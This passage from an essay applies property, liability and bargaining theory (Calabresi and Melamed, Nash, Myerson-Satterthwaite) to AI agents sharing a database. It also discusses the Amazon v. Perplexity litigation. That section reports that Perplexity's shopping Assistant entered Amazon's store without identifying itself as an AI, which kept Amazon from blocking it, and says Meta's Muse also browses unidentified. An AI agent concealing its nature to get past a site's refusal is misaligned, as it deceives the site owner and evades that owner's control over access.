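| B, property rule | A may run only if B consents | Nothing runs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, liability rule | A may run without asking, but owes B its loss | A runs and pays 50; B buys no cache | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| A, property rule | A may run; B can only offer it money to stop | A runs; B buys the cache | 80 | −30 | 50 |
| A, liability rule | A may run unless B orders it to stop and pays it 80 | A runs; B buys the cache | 80 | −30 | 50 |
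| B, inalienability rule | A may not run, even with B's consent | Nothing runs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agents can bargain freely and know each other's values, they reach 50 under every rule except the last.

The rules also differ in what an agent must find out before it acts. Under B's veto, A's agent looks for a recorded consent and stops if there is none. If A must pay damages instead, its agent has to estimate them and compare them with what the batch is worth. When B can stop A for a set payment, A's agent simply runs the batch, and B's agent has to work out whether stopping it is worth the payment. Under the inalienability rule, A's agent needs to know only whether the ban covers the batch, even if B offers to sell its consent.

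### Getting the compensation right

Damages of 50 produce a total of only 30 because they cover whatever B loses. B's principal ends up with zero whether or not B buys the cache, so B has no reason to buy one. The operator could limit damages to the loss B could not reasonably have avoided, which is 30. B would then buy the cache, and the total would rise to 50. But to set this limit, the operator must know that caches exist and what they cost, and bargaining was supposed to make that kind of knowledge unnecessary.

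A fee fixed in advance avoids this problem. If A owes 50 for the batch whatever B loses, B buys the cache and keeps the difference of 20. Bargaining can also solve it, because A would pay B to buy the cache if this cut A's bill from 50 to 30.

Suppose the operator wrongly sets the fee at 90. A's principal would lose 10 by running the batch, so A stops and the total is 0. B can still waive the fee and accept any payment between 30 and 80, which brings the total back to 50. A fee that exceeds the batch's value therefore works like a veto.

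A fee that is too low causes the opposite mistake. If the batch is worth only 20 and the fee is 10, A runs it and the total is 20 − 30 = −10. B can prevent this by paying A between 10 and 20 to stay idle, but only if the two agents can make a deal in time.

Calabresi and Melamed give an example where it makes sense for B to pay to stop A. A factory burns cheap coal, employs poor workers and pollutes a rich neighbourhood. Banning the smoke or charging the factory damages might put the workers out of work. If the homeowners can make the factory switch to better coal at their own expense, the air improves and the workers keep their jobs. Courts rarely use this rule, because they would have to work out how much each homeowner benefits and collect a share from each. The operator of a database already bills its users, so it could collect the money more easily, although it would still have to estimate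 who benefits.

### Why consent can fail

Calabresi and Melamed's main argument for liability rules is that negotiation can be too expensive even when a transfer would help everyone. They imagine a town that wants to turn a tract called Guidacres into a park. The tract's 1,000 owners each value their parcel at $8,000, or $8 million in total, and the town's 100,000 citizens would each pay $100 for the park, or $10 million in total. The deal may still fail. Owners who guess that the town would pay more have a reason to hold out for a share of the extra $2 million, and if enough of them do, the price exceeds $10 million. Citizens can also spoil the deal by understating what the park is worth to them and hoping that others will pay.

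An owner gains nothing by holding out if the town can take the land at an official price. *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986) sets out the standard argument that the party who values the entitlement most can take it and pay damages, which gives the same result as successful bargaining.

The argument for consent is that the official price may be wrong. An owner who asks for $12,000 when the neighbours sold for $10,000 may be holding out for more money, or may be attached to the land, and nobody else can easily tell. If the official price is too low, someone may take the land even though the owner values it more than they do, and a veto lets the owner prevent that.

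Calabresi and Melamed explain why the law does not simply charge thieves for what they steal. Even if the police caught every thief, a thief's willingness to pay an estimated value would not prove that the thief valued the thing more than its owner did. The penalty therefore has to exceed the estimate, or anyone could turn a property rule into a liability rule by taking first and paying later.

They treat drivers differently because a driver does not know in advance whom an accident will injure, so cannot negotiate with the victims. A thief knows whose property he is taking and could have offered to buy it. A designer can apply the same test to AI agents. Agent A knows before it starts that its batch will slow B, so it can ask for B's consent. An agent whose routine searches occasionally delay some unknown user is more like the driver, so compensation suits it better.

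Their reasons for inalienability concern sales that would cause problems even if both parties agreed. A sale may harm many outsiders who could not organise to prevent it, or cause a harm that nobody can acceptably put a price on. People may also want to bind themselves against temptation, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. Under an inalienability rule, an AI agent may not negotiate certain deals at all. This leaves open which harms justify giving up those deals.

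### Compensation based on rough estimates

The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made a more general case for liability rules in *Property Rules Versus Liability Rules* (1996). They showed that when the parties cannot bargain, compensation can work well even if the authority knows only the average harm. The party causing the harm knows what its activity is worth, and a charge equal to the average harm makes it use that knowledge.

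In the database example without the cache, the operator might know only that a batch is equally likely to be worth 20 or 80 to A and, independently, equally likely to cost B 10 or 50. If B holds a veto and the agents cannot bargain, nothing runs. If A may always run, the average net gain per batch is 50 − 30 = 20. If A must pay the average harm of 30, it runs only the half of the batches worth 80, and the average across all batches is (80 − 30) / 2 = 25. An operator who knew every value and cost could do only slightly better, averaging 27.5.

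Kaplow and Shavell did not extend this conclusion to taking possessions. An object worth a lot to its owner is usually worth a lot to other people too, so takers would choose the items that the official price undervalues. Suppose computing slots are worth 90 in busy hours and 10 in quiet ones, and anyone may take a slot by paying its holder the average value of 50. Agents would take only the busy slots. The holders would lose 40 per slot, with no gain in total value, and could then take the slots back at the same price. Kaplow and Shavell concluded that property rules usually protect possessions better, while liability rules have an advantage for harmful side effects such as pollution. A's delay of B is a side effect, but a reserved slot is closer to a possession.

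### Whether compensation encourages honest bargaining

The comparison changes when the agents can bargain but neither knows how much the other values the entitlement. Under a veto, B can only sell, so it has reason to exaggerate its loss. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Eric Talley argued in *Solomonic Bargaining* (1995) that a liability rule reduces this incentive by dividing the entitlement between the parties.

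In the database example, suppose again that A owes B 30 for each batch it runs. If B loses only 10 per batch, it profits when A runs one and may offer a discount to attract more. If B loses 50, it would rather pay A to stay away. Because B could be either a seller or a buyer, it can miss a profitable sale by exaggerating its loss or lose protection by understating it. A can also infer from the kind of offer B makes whether B's loss is above or below 30. Ayres and Talley therefore argue that compensation could help the parties make a deal, as well as replace deals that fail.

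Kaplow and Shavell replied in *Do Liability Rules Facilitate Bargaining?* (1995) that there is no general reason to expect liability rules to improve bargaining. They attributed the advantage of these rules mainly to the takings that go ahead without a deal.

The database example supports their caution. Let B make A one final offer, without knowing whether A's batch is worth 20 or 80.

| Rule | Average total without bargaining | Average total if B makes one final offer |
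|---|---|---|
| B holds a veto | 0 | 25 |
| A may run | 20 | 27.5 |
| A may run if it pays 30 | 25 | 25 |

If B has a veto, its best strategy is to ask for 80 regardless of its own loss, so only the batches worth 80 run. If A may run batches freely and B would lose 50, B offers A slightly more than 20 to stop. A accepts only when its batch is worth 20, which is exactly when stopping is efficient.

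Under the liability rule, the agents forgo the batches that are worth 20 to A and cost B only 10. B could get A to pay for these batches by cutting the price to 20, but then A would also pay only 20 for the batches worth 80. The discount would give B a certain gain of 10, and keeping the price where it is gives B an even chance of gaining 20, so B has no reason to offer the discount. Compensation is the best of the three rules when the agents cannot talk, but in this example it is no longer ahead when they can. Different values could change the ranking.

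The dispute continued long after the 1990s. *Optional Law in Property* describes a large literature arguing that Calabresi and Melamed were wrong to prefer property rules when transaction costs are low. Several property scholars replied that the examples in this literature do not come from property law, where they think property rules should remain the default.

### The low information cost of exclusion

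In *Property and Property Rules* (2004), the legal scholar Henry Smith defended property rules on the grounds that people need little information to follow and enforce them. Most of the models above identify the rule that gives the best result for a known conflict between two known parties, whereas Smith considered what everyone has to know for the rule to work. A right to exclude relies on a simple signal, such as a boundary. Outsiders need to know only that they must keep out unless they have permission, and officials need to know only whether somebody crossed the boundary. Neither has to find out how the owner uses the resource or what each use is worth.

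Under a liability rule, an official has to value those uses, including ones the owner has only begun to think about. Takers also gain by searching for whatever the official has undervalued. Smith accepted that some conflicts justify more detailed rules about particular uses, and thought that how hard it is to gather the information should help decide which conflicts get them.

In software, a rule of exclusion is a check at the gate, like the operator's check for a paid consent. The check is simple, but it also stops valuable batches whenever the agents fail to make a deal.

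### Consent when agents negotiate cheaply

Calabresi and Melamed wrote that where transactions are easy, the law can use property rules even when it is unclear who should hold the entitlement, because the parties will correct a mistaken allocation by trading. If agents make deals easier to arrange, as Shahidi and colleagues expect, this reasoning should apply to more cases.

An agent can also consent in advance. B's agent could post a price of 55 for a batch of a certain size, and A's agent could accept it in milliseconds. This is as quick for A as a liability rule, since A runs the batch and pays a known sum. But B chose the sum, so the operator does not have to estimate B's loss. This weakens the case for compensation where speed was its main advantage.

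Fast communication does not solve the problem of holdouts, though. Suppose A's batch delays 1,000 principals, who lose 0.03 each, or 30 in total. If each of them holds a veto, A's agent can contact them all within a second, but any one of them can demand a large part of the remaining 50. Their agents might hold out longer than people would, since they lose little by waiting. If A instead holds the right to run the batch, each principal can leave it to the others to pay A to stop. Compensation still has a clear advantage in such cases, and a rule that lets a majority consent for everyone might have one too.

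Easy negotiation strengthens the case for requiring consent mostly where an agent can identify a few affected parties before it acts. Even there, it removes an objection to consent without showing that consent is better, because the parties can also easily negotiate their own terms under a liability rule, which requires only compensation. The case for consent still depends on the entitlement holder knowing its own losses better than the operator does.

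### Compensation for thousands of small takings

A liability rule works only if someone notices each taking, attributes it and prices it. Suppose an agent sends 2,000 excess queries a second, each costing B's principal a cent. No single query is worth a claim, but together they cost $72,000 an hour. If nobody prices them, the agent pays nothing and the rule in effect allows it to keep taking.

Incomplete detection weakens the rule in the same way. If the operator charges for only one excess batch in ten, a batch that does 50 of harm costs A an average of 5, so A would run it even if the batch were worth only 20 to A. To keep the average payment at 50, the operator would have to charge 500 for each batch it catches. Calabresi and Melamed acknowledged that penalties must account for thieves who escape. The cost of enforcement, including identifying the responsible principal and collecting the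 money, also affects the choice of rule.

These claims would be particularly hard to prove in negligence, which requires both fault and causation. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, explains that a victim may be unable to tell whether a harm was caused by careless development or use of an AI agent, or would have happened even with a well-made agent. Herbosch suggests borrowing from medical malpractice law, where courts sometimes multiply the patient's loss by the probability that the doctor's error caused it. If there is a 40% chance that A's excess queries caused a delay costing 50, A would owe 20. This may be reasonable for one large loss, but nobody could argue over the probability for each of 2,000 queries a second.

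A metered fee avoids most of this. The database already counts queries, so the operator could charge a cent for each excess one without asking about fault. The number of takings is therefore a much weaker objection to automatic fees than to compensation decided claim by claim. But agents can exploit an error in a fee very quickly. If an excess query costs B two cents, the same agent leaves B's principal $72,000 an hour short, even after paying every fee. The operator could limit how many excess queries an agent may buy at that fee and require consent for any more. Liability rules can also take less familiar forms, such as an option-to-own, which lets a party secure a right by paying a price fixed in advance.

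### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

A dispute over shopping agents has brought these questions before American courts. Perplexity, an AI startup, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on websites for its user. Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store. The Assistant entered anyway, without identifying itself as an AI agent, which would have let Amazon block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

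On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained. Such an injunction works as a property rule. Perplexity would have needed Amazon's consent as well as the customer's permission, and Amazon could have refused at any price. Perplexity could not have chosen to continue without consent and pay for any damage. An appeals court paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

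On August 4 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals cancelled the injunction. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, explained that the Assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but do not contact Amazon's servers directly. The court concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers, with the Assistant as a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win under either law. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, the ruling mainly concerned whether Amazon had an entitlement. Under these laws, Amazon probably had no right against Perplexity that an injunction could protect.

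The ruling is narrow. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that an agent with more autonomy, or one whose developer's servers contact the website directly, could still fall under the anti-hacking laws. The court also left open claims based on tort law and Amazon's terms of service.

Some of Calabresi and Melamed's reasons for requiring consent fit this dispute well. The companies had talked before the launch, so they could have negotiated. Amazon's losses would also be hard to value, which Calabresi and Melamed treat as a reason to prefer consent to damages. Amazon argued that the Assistant might spoil shopping on its site by choosing worse products or delivery options, but Judge Smith found this harm abstract and the evidence for it weak. Because a company seeking a preliminary injunction has to show that it is likely to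 suffer irreparable harm, this vagueness counted against Amazon. A designer who wants to protect such interests should write a consent requirement into the rules from the start, as courts may be reluctant to impose one later.

Amazon's veto also might not lead to an efficient result. Shoppers may benefit from the Assistant, but they take no part in negotiations between Amazon and Perplexity. Amazon has its own AI agents, and Perplexity says the suit is an attempt to suppress a competitor. If so, Amazon could profit from refusing access even when the Assistant's benefits outweigh its harms.

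In August, Amazon asked the court to rehear the case. It argued that website owners are "entitled, and best positioned" to guard against the harm that agents might do (MLex, 2026). This argument could also count against Amazon, because Calabresi and Melamed would generally put the cost of a harm on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. If that is Amazon, efficiency could favour letting the agents in and leaving Amazon to take precautions. Herbosch's argument that an agent's developer is usually best placed to prevent harm would support Amazon better.

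The court refused Amazon's request on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law, and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The August ruling applied only to the facts before the court at the time, so new evidence about how the Assistant works could matter a great deal.

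Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the day before it filed the complaint, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon did not need an injunction to do this. In Hohfeld's terms, a company may have a liberty to send its agent to a website but no claim that the website serve it. Blocking gives Amazon much of what a property rule would, but only against agents it can recognise, and Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing.

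The move to contract law could also change the form of protection. Amazon's customers agreed to its terms of service, but it is less clear how far those terms bind Perplexity. Even if Amazon proves a breach of contract, American courts usually award damages and order the defendant to stop only in some cases. If Amazon won damages alone, Perplexity could keep sending the Assistant to the store as long as it was willing to pay them.

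## Deciding who holds each entitlement at the start

In the bulk-query example, B's principal holds a veto only because the operator wrote the rule that way. The operator could instead have let A run. According to the Coase theorem, this choice affects only how the two principals divide the gains if bargaining works perfectly. When it doesn't, the choice can also affect which queries run and whether anyone spends money on using the database better.

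### What each side falls back on

The mathematician John Nash proposed a standard way to predict how two parties will divide a gain. Let d_A and d_B be what the two principals get if talks fail, which together make up the disagreement point. Let u_A and u_B be what they get from an agreement. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two gains:

(u_A − d_A)(u_B − d_B).

Under B's veto, both principals get zero without a deal. At a price p, A's principal gains 80 − p, and B's principal gains p − 30 after buying the cache. Nash's solution is the price that maximizes the product of these gains, (80 − p)(p − 30). That price is 55, the equal split from the earlier example. When the parties can pay each other freely, Nash's solution always divides the gain equally, so which principal ends up with more depends on the disagreement point.

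| Rule | A and B without a deal | Gain from a deal | Final result for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A may run | 80, −30 | 0 | 80, −30 |
| A may run but owes B its actual loss | 30, 0 | 20 | 40, 10 |
| A may run for a fixed fee of 50 | 30, 20 | 0 | 30, 20 |
| B holds a veto | 0, 0 | 50 | 25, 25 |

The total is 50 in every row, but A's principal gets anywhere from 25 to 80.

The disagreement point depends on more than the operator's rule. If another database would run A's batch for 60, A's principal could make 20 without B, and the price of B's consent would fall from 55 to 45. A could also lower the price by making B's position worse. The written-out entry lets A send up to 100 queries a minute, whatever delay they cause. Suppose A's agent warns that if the talks fail, it will send those queries in B's busiest minutes, costing B's principal 20. The disagreement point becomes (0, −20) and the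 price again falls to 45, so A gains 10 without carrying out the threat.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, argued that bargaining theory lacks a concept for dealing with this problem. Nash's solution treats the disagreement point as constant, but what people do during a negotiation can change what happens to them outside it. Someone threatened in a business meeting may go to the police instead of home. Nash wrote about this limitation in 1953. In Critch's account, the disagreement point is constant only if people have a safe place to walk away to, which for many is their home. Norms against threatening others or interfering in their homes therefore make bargaining simpler.

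Critch uses "boundary" for whatever separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a fence, a firewall or a national border. To find the disagreement point, Critch would first look for a strong physical boundary that each side can retreat behind. If there isn't one, a social convention might protect a weaker boundary. If there is no convention either, one can ask whether the parties, before they knew which side they would be on, would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries. Critch offers this as a research idea and does not prove that it picks out a single disagreement point.

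The idea fits agents that run on separate machines, since each can stop negotiating and carry on with its own work. It is harder to apply to the database, because A and B share a machine that neither owns. The operator could create a boundary by reserving some capacity for B that A's queries cannot use, which would remove A's threat. But the operator would still have to decide how much to reserve. A runs its batch if others leave it alone, and B gets fast answers if others leave it alone, but both cannot happen at once. The idea of a boundary does not determine which should count as the starting position.

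### How the first holder can affect the final use

The earlier example of a principal with only 20 to spend showed that a tight budget can make the final use depend on who starts with the right. The same can happen when everyone has enough money, unless preferences are quasi-linear, the condition that Lü credits to Hurwicz:

U(q, m) = v(q) + m,

where q is the amount of the resource and m is money.

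Suppose instead that B's principal has 60, cannot buy a cache, and gets a utility of m from having m in money when the database is slow, but 2m when it is fast. If A has the right to run its batch, B's principal would pay at most 30 to stop it, because 2 × (60 − 30) = 60, the same utility it would have with slow answers. If B holds a veto, its principal starts with a utility of 2 × 60 = 120 and would need another 60 in money to accept slow answers. A batch worth 45 to A therefore runs if A has the right, but not if B has a veto. Bargaining has worked in both cases, and no further trade would help both sides.

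Krier gives the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because the farmer needs cash immediately. This effect of wealth should be small when a deal involves a tiny part of what each principal owns, as most deals over database queries would. It matters more when the entitlement is one of the most valuable things its holder has.

Psychology can produce a similar gap even when little money is involved. The textbook proof of the Coase theorem assumes no endowment effect, but Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler demonstrated one in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990). They gave mugs to a random half of a group of students and let the students trade. Since chance had decided who got a mug, about half the mugs should have changed hands, but far fewer did. Owners typically asked for about twice what the other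 students would pay.

The same gap could block an agreement about the database. Suppose the delay costs B's principal 30, but the principal tells its agent to accept no less than 60. If B has a veto, a batch worth 50 does not run, although it would have created a net gain of 20. If A has the right to run the batch, B's agent offers at most 30 to stop it, and the batch runs.

The students also traded tokens redeemable for a stated amount of cash, and they did so about as often as theory predicted. An AI agent with a fixed minimum price is in much the same position as a student selling a token. However, the user may have set that minimum by asking how much it would take to give up the veto, in which case the agent's instructions would already reflect the endowment effect. A language model might also have learned the effect from human writing. Krier leaves open whether agents should correct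 for it or represent their users as they are.

### When neither side knows the other's value

Bargaining can also fail between parties who have plenty of money and no attachment to what they hold. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a seller and a buyer who each know only their own value for an object. They proved that no set of bargaining rules can meet all of these conditions:

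- The object goes to the buyer whenever the buyer values it more.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider adds money.

The proof assumes that each value can fall anywhere within a range and that the two ranges overlap. It covers every procedure, including those with many rounds of offers.

Let B be the seller of a consent and A the buyer, and let each one's value be equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Write x for A's value minus B's. Positive differences occur with density 1 − x, so if every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain would be

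∫₀¹ x(1 − x) dx = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

A scheme that rewards honesty shows why the agents cannot achieve this. When A reports the higher value, A pays the value B reported and B receives the value A reported. Neither can get a better price by lying, but the scheme pays out more than it collects on each trade, by the difference between the two values. On average it needs a subsidy of 1/6, which equals the average gains from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other efficient scheme needs a smaller subsidy.

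Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades have to fail. In this uniform case, Myerson and Satterthwaite found that the values must differ by at least 1/2 on average in the trades that go ahead. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average difference would be only 1/3. The cheapest way to raise it is to drop the trades with the smallest gains. If only differences of at least c lead to a trade, the average is (1 + 2c)/3, which reaches 1/2 when c = 1/4. The best attainable gain is therefore

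∫ from 1/4 to 1 of x(1 − x) dx = 9/64,

or about 84% of the full 1/6. The agents miss 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones.

A simple auction reaches this limit. Each side names a price, and if A's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, where each side's strategy is the best reply to the other's, B asks for 2/3 of its value plus 1/4, and A offers 2/3 of its value plus 1/12. If the consent is worth 0.4 to B and 0.6 to A, B asks for about 0.52 and A offers about 0.48, so they make no deal and miss a joint gain of 0.2.

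Giving the entitlement to A instead would not solve the problem, because B would then be the buyer and face the same difficulty. But it would change who ends up with the entitlement when the two values are within 1/4 of each other, which happens 7 times in 16, because the entitlement then stays with whoever had it first. The first assignment therefore matters most when the designer has some idea of who values the entitlement more.

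The theorem does not apply when each side has only a few possible values, so in the earlier comparison of legal rules, B's single offer could achieve the full gain when A's batch was worth either 20 or 80. The theorem also assumes that both sides reason their way to an equilibrium, which people new to a game often fail to do. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, considered traders who reason only one or two steps ahead. One-step traders choose their best reply to an opponent who names prices at random. In the uniform case, a pair of them bid too aggressively and gain less from the auction than equilibrium traders. Two-step traders bid less aggressively and gain more.

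A fixed price makes this reasoning unnecessary. If the operator sets the price at 1/2 and lets each side accept or refuse, neither can gain by misrepresenting its value, and the average gain is 1/8, which is 8/9 of the best attainable amount. The operator has to choose the price sensibly, but *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that some fixed price achieves at least half of the full gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

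### Dividing the entitlement

Myerson and Satterthwaite's result depends on one party holding the whole entitlement. Shared ownership weakens the incentive to lie because each party might end up either buying or selling, which is the same reason Ayres and Talley gave in favour of liability rules. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) showed in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* that shared ownership can make efficient trade possible.

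For two owners with values again uniform from 0 to 1, one can work out how evenly they must share. Suppose an owner has a share r and values the whole entitlement at v. In an efficient procedure the higher value wins, so this owner wins with probability v. For honesty to pay, its expected payoff must rise with v at the same rate. The owner must also expect at least rv, the value of keeping its share. This condition is hardest to meet when v = r, because the owner then expects on average neither to buy nor to sell. Averaged over all values of v, the owner's expected payoff must be at least

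1/6 + r²/2.

The higher of the two values averages 2/3, which is all there is to divide. If the shares are r₁ and r₂, the procedure can therefore satisfy both owners only if

r₁² + r₂² ≤ 2/3.

This holds as long as neither owner has more than about 79%. With a sole owner, the two required payoffs add up to 5/6. This exceeds 2/3 by 1/6, the subsidy that Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated. With equal shares, the payoffs add up to 7/12, which leaves a surplus of 1/12.

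Cramton and colleagues also designed a bidding game that works whenever efficient trade is possible. With two equal owners, the higher bidder gets the whole entitlement and pays the other the difference between their bids. In equilibrium, each owner bids half the square of its value for the whole entitlement. If the values are 0.8 and 0.4, the bids are 0.32 and 0.08. The winner pays 0.24 for an entitlement it values at 0.8 and ends with 0.56, compared with 0.4 from keeping its half. The loser receives 0.24 for a half share it valued at 0.2.

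The owners must commit to the game before they see the bids, because they gain only on average. If the values were 0.8 and 0.7, the loser would receive 0.075 for a half share worth 0.35 to it, and would back out if it could. When the shares are unequal, the larger owner also needs a payment before the bidding starts, which the designer can calculate only by knowing how likely different values are. A more ordinary auction, in which the winner buys out the other owner at a price based on the bids, does not require this knowledge, but in the uniform case it works only if neither owner has more than 57.7%.

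The operator could divide the bulk-query entitlement by announcing that a coin toss will decide who holds it unless the agents agree beforehand. This would in effect give each principal a half share. The agents would have to bargain before the toss, because afterwards one principal would hold the whole entitlement. Cramton and colleagues likewise argued that, when the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) planned to allocate mobile-phone licences by lottery, the applicants would have done better to band together and use the bidding game than to go through with the lottery and let the winner resell.

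Their model makes the strong assumption that a half share is worth half as much as the whole, so it would not fit a case where A gets half the spare capacity but A's batch is useless unless it runs in full. It also makes the strong assumption that each owner has enough money to buy out the other, a condition Pommey examines in detail in *Partnership Dissolution with Cash-Constrained Agents*. A designer should therefore be wary of using this method for principals with very unequal budgets.

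### Investment and the option to own

The first assignment also affects what people do before they bargain. Suppose A's principal could spend 30 on better software that would raise the value of its batch from 80 to 120. The investment is worthwhile because it adds 40 in value. But if B holds a veto and the agents split the gain from a deal equally, the price of B's consent rises from 55 to 75. A's principal would keep only 20 of the added value, less than the 30 it would spend, so it does not invest. Economists call this the hold-up problem, in which one party pays for an improvement and another can then demand part of what it produces.

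Giving A the right to run would solve this problem, but anyone who later found a better use for the capacity would have to buy it from A, and private information might prevent the deal. The operator could instead leave B with the veto but give A an option to run the batch for 55. Investing would then raise the payoff to A's principal from 25 to 120 − 55 = 65, so the principal would keep the whole gain of 40. If the batch turned out to be worth only 20, A would not use the option and B would keep its fast answers.

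Dworczak and Muir (2024), in *A mechanism-design approach to property rights*, studied which rights work best in this kind of situation. In their model, a designer gives a user a menu of rights, and the user decides whether to invest. Another party, such as a landlord or regulator, then sets the terms on which the resource changes hands. Those terms must leave the user at least as well off as its best right would. Each right consists of a share x of the resource and a payment t:

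- (1, 0) is full ownership.
- (1, p) is an option to own at price p.
- (y, 0), with y between 0 and 1, is partial ownership, or ownership with probability y.
- (0, −p) lets the user demand a payment of p for giving up the resource.

Dworczak and Muir proved that the designer never needs more than two rights on the menu, and that one of them can be an option to own. A price of zero makes the option equivalent to full ownership, and a very high price makes it worthless, so the designer can adjust the user's protection by changing the price. The option alone is enough if it gives the user sufficient reason to invest. If investing is very costly, the designer may have to add a second right, which is a cash payment for investing if the designer can verify the investment, and partial ownership if not.

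One application concerns a tenant who can improve a rented property. Once the tenant has invested, the landlord can charge more than the market rent because moving is costly. In a simple version where everyone knows the future market rent, the best rule lets the tenant renew the lease at that rent. This stops the landlord from profiting from the tenant's investment, and a tenant who values the property at less than the market rent still leaves.

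An option is not always best. In the paper's example of a radio spectrum licence, a regulator who cares only about efficiency should give the licence holder no right to renew, because the regulator's later procedure for reallocating the spectrum already rewards useful investment. If the regulator will later be tempted to raise revenue, a partial right can work better than an option. The model also has only one user, so the operator can use it to design A's right but not to choose between A and B.

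### Law, auctions, first use and equal budgets

Krier proposes starting from existing law, which favours people who already hold rights, including those who invested because they expected to keep them. He warns that constantly renegotiating property rights would destroy incentives to invest. He also calls current political systems slow and captured by special interests, and hopes agents could improve them by helping citizens deliberate. But existing law is less useful for new kinds of entitlement. The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity shows that courts may not yet know who holds the right to admit a shopping agent, and few statutes mention bulk queries.

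An auction gives the entitlement to the highest bidder and the money to the operator. It is most informative when the agents cannot bargain later. A's principal would then bid up to 80 for the right to run the batch, B's would bid up to 30 to prevent it, and the right would go to the more valuable use. If the agents expect to bargain afterwards and split the gain equally, the right is worth 55 to each principal, because holding it would leave A's with 80 instead of 25, and B's with 25 instead of −30. The auction would then tie without showing which use is worth more, though later bargaining could still correct a poor assignment.

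Under a first-use rule, whoever starts using a resource first gets the right to keep using it. Several western American states allocate river water this way. The operator needs little more than a reliable log, and early users can invest without fearing that latecomers will displace them. But the rule favours speed, and AI agents can act very quickly. If the right is worth 55 to either principal, each has a reason to spend money on claiming it first, perhaps by sending pointless queries, and this spending could use up much of the right's value.

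Giving every user the same budget favours people with little money. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, suggest giving each user the same initial amount of a virtual currency, which agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power, datasets and priority slots. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined shipwreck survivors dividing an island's resources by auction, each starting with the same number of clamshells. The division passes his "envy test" if nobody would prefer another person's resources and unspent currency to their own. Equal budgets help meet this test because, if everyone faces the same prices, anyone could have bought what another person bought.

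Under this scheme, a poor user who urgently needs the database at noon can outbid a rich one who can easily wait. Rich users would regain their advantage if they could buy the currency with ordinary money, so the designer would have to restrict such purchases. The designer would also have to allocate budgets by user rather than by agent, as with the query quota. Tomašev and colleagues add that people who have no agent, or do not want one in the market, would need another way to have their preferences counted.

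Users with equal budgets can get unequal results if one has a more capable agent. Suppose two users each have 100 credits and computing slots cost 10 credits each. Each agent buys ten slots, but one completes nine tasks with them and the other completes four. The allocation still passes the envy test because the two bundles are identical. The user with the weaker agent would envy the other user's agent, but the auction does not redistribute agents.

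Tomašev and colleagues hope that equal currency would reduce the advantage of having a better agent, but concede that better agents may bid more effectively and make better use of what they buy. An agent that judges prices badly might pay 14 credits for a slot that another gets for 10, and end up with seven slots instead of ten. Such differences could accumulate quickly because agents trade so often. Larger budgets could compensate users with weaker agents, but the designer would have to measure each agent's ability, and users would have a reason to make their agents look worse than they are. Krier proposes that governments or charities provide a basic agent to people who cannot afford one. This addresses the gap more directly, although a basic agent would still have to bargain with better ones.

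## Setting up bargaining and binding contracts

Once each entitlement has a holder, the operator of the database has to decide who may make offers, what the agents may trade, whether they may pay each other, what makes a deal binding, and what happens when an agent breaks one.

The right to make offers is valuable. If only B may name a price, B keeps the whole gain, as in the textbook proof of the Coase theorem. If only A may, A offers 30 and keeps the whole gain. An equal split, at a price of 55, is more likely if both can make offers.

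The written-out entry lets B sell its consent to one batch but not the veto itself. The operator could also let the agents trade promises, such as a promise by A to run its batches only at night, or combine several things in one deal. For example, A might give up part of its noon quota in return for B's consent to a batch at midnight. Swaps like this can work without money, but only if each agent has something the other wants. In the original example, A can offer B only payment, so a ban on payments would prevent the batch from running and leave the total at zero.

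A contract is binding if something other than the parties' goodwill carries out its terms or penalises a breach. When A buys consent to a batch, the operator's program enforces the deal by admitting the queries only after the payment arrives. Promises about future conduct need further enforcement. Suppose A holds the right to run, its batch is worth only 20, and B pays it 25 to stay idle for the afternoon. A could take the money and run the batch anyway. To prevent this, the operator can hold the 25 in escrow until the log shows that A stayed idle.

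Losing the payment may be too small a penalty. If the batch turns out at three o'clock to be worth 40, A gains by breaking the promise and forfeiting the 25. By then it is too late for B to buy a cache, so B loses 50 and the total falls by 10. If the operator makes A pay B a further 25, A breaks the promise only when the batch is worth more than the 50 that B loses. A much larger fine would in effect require A to get B's agreement before running.

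### Bargaining while both agents are learning

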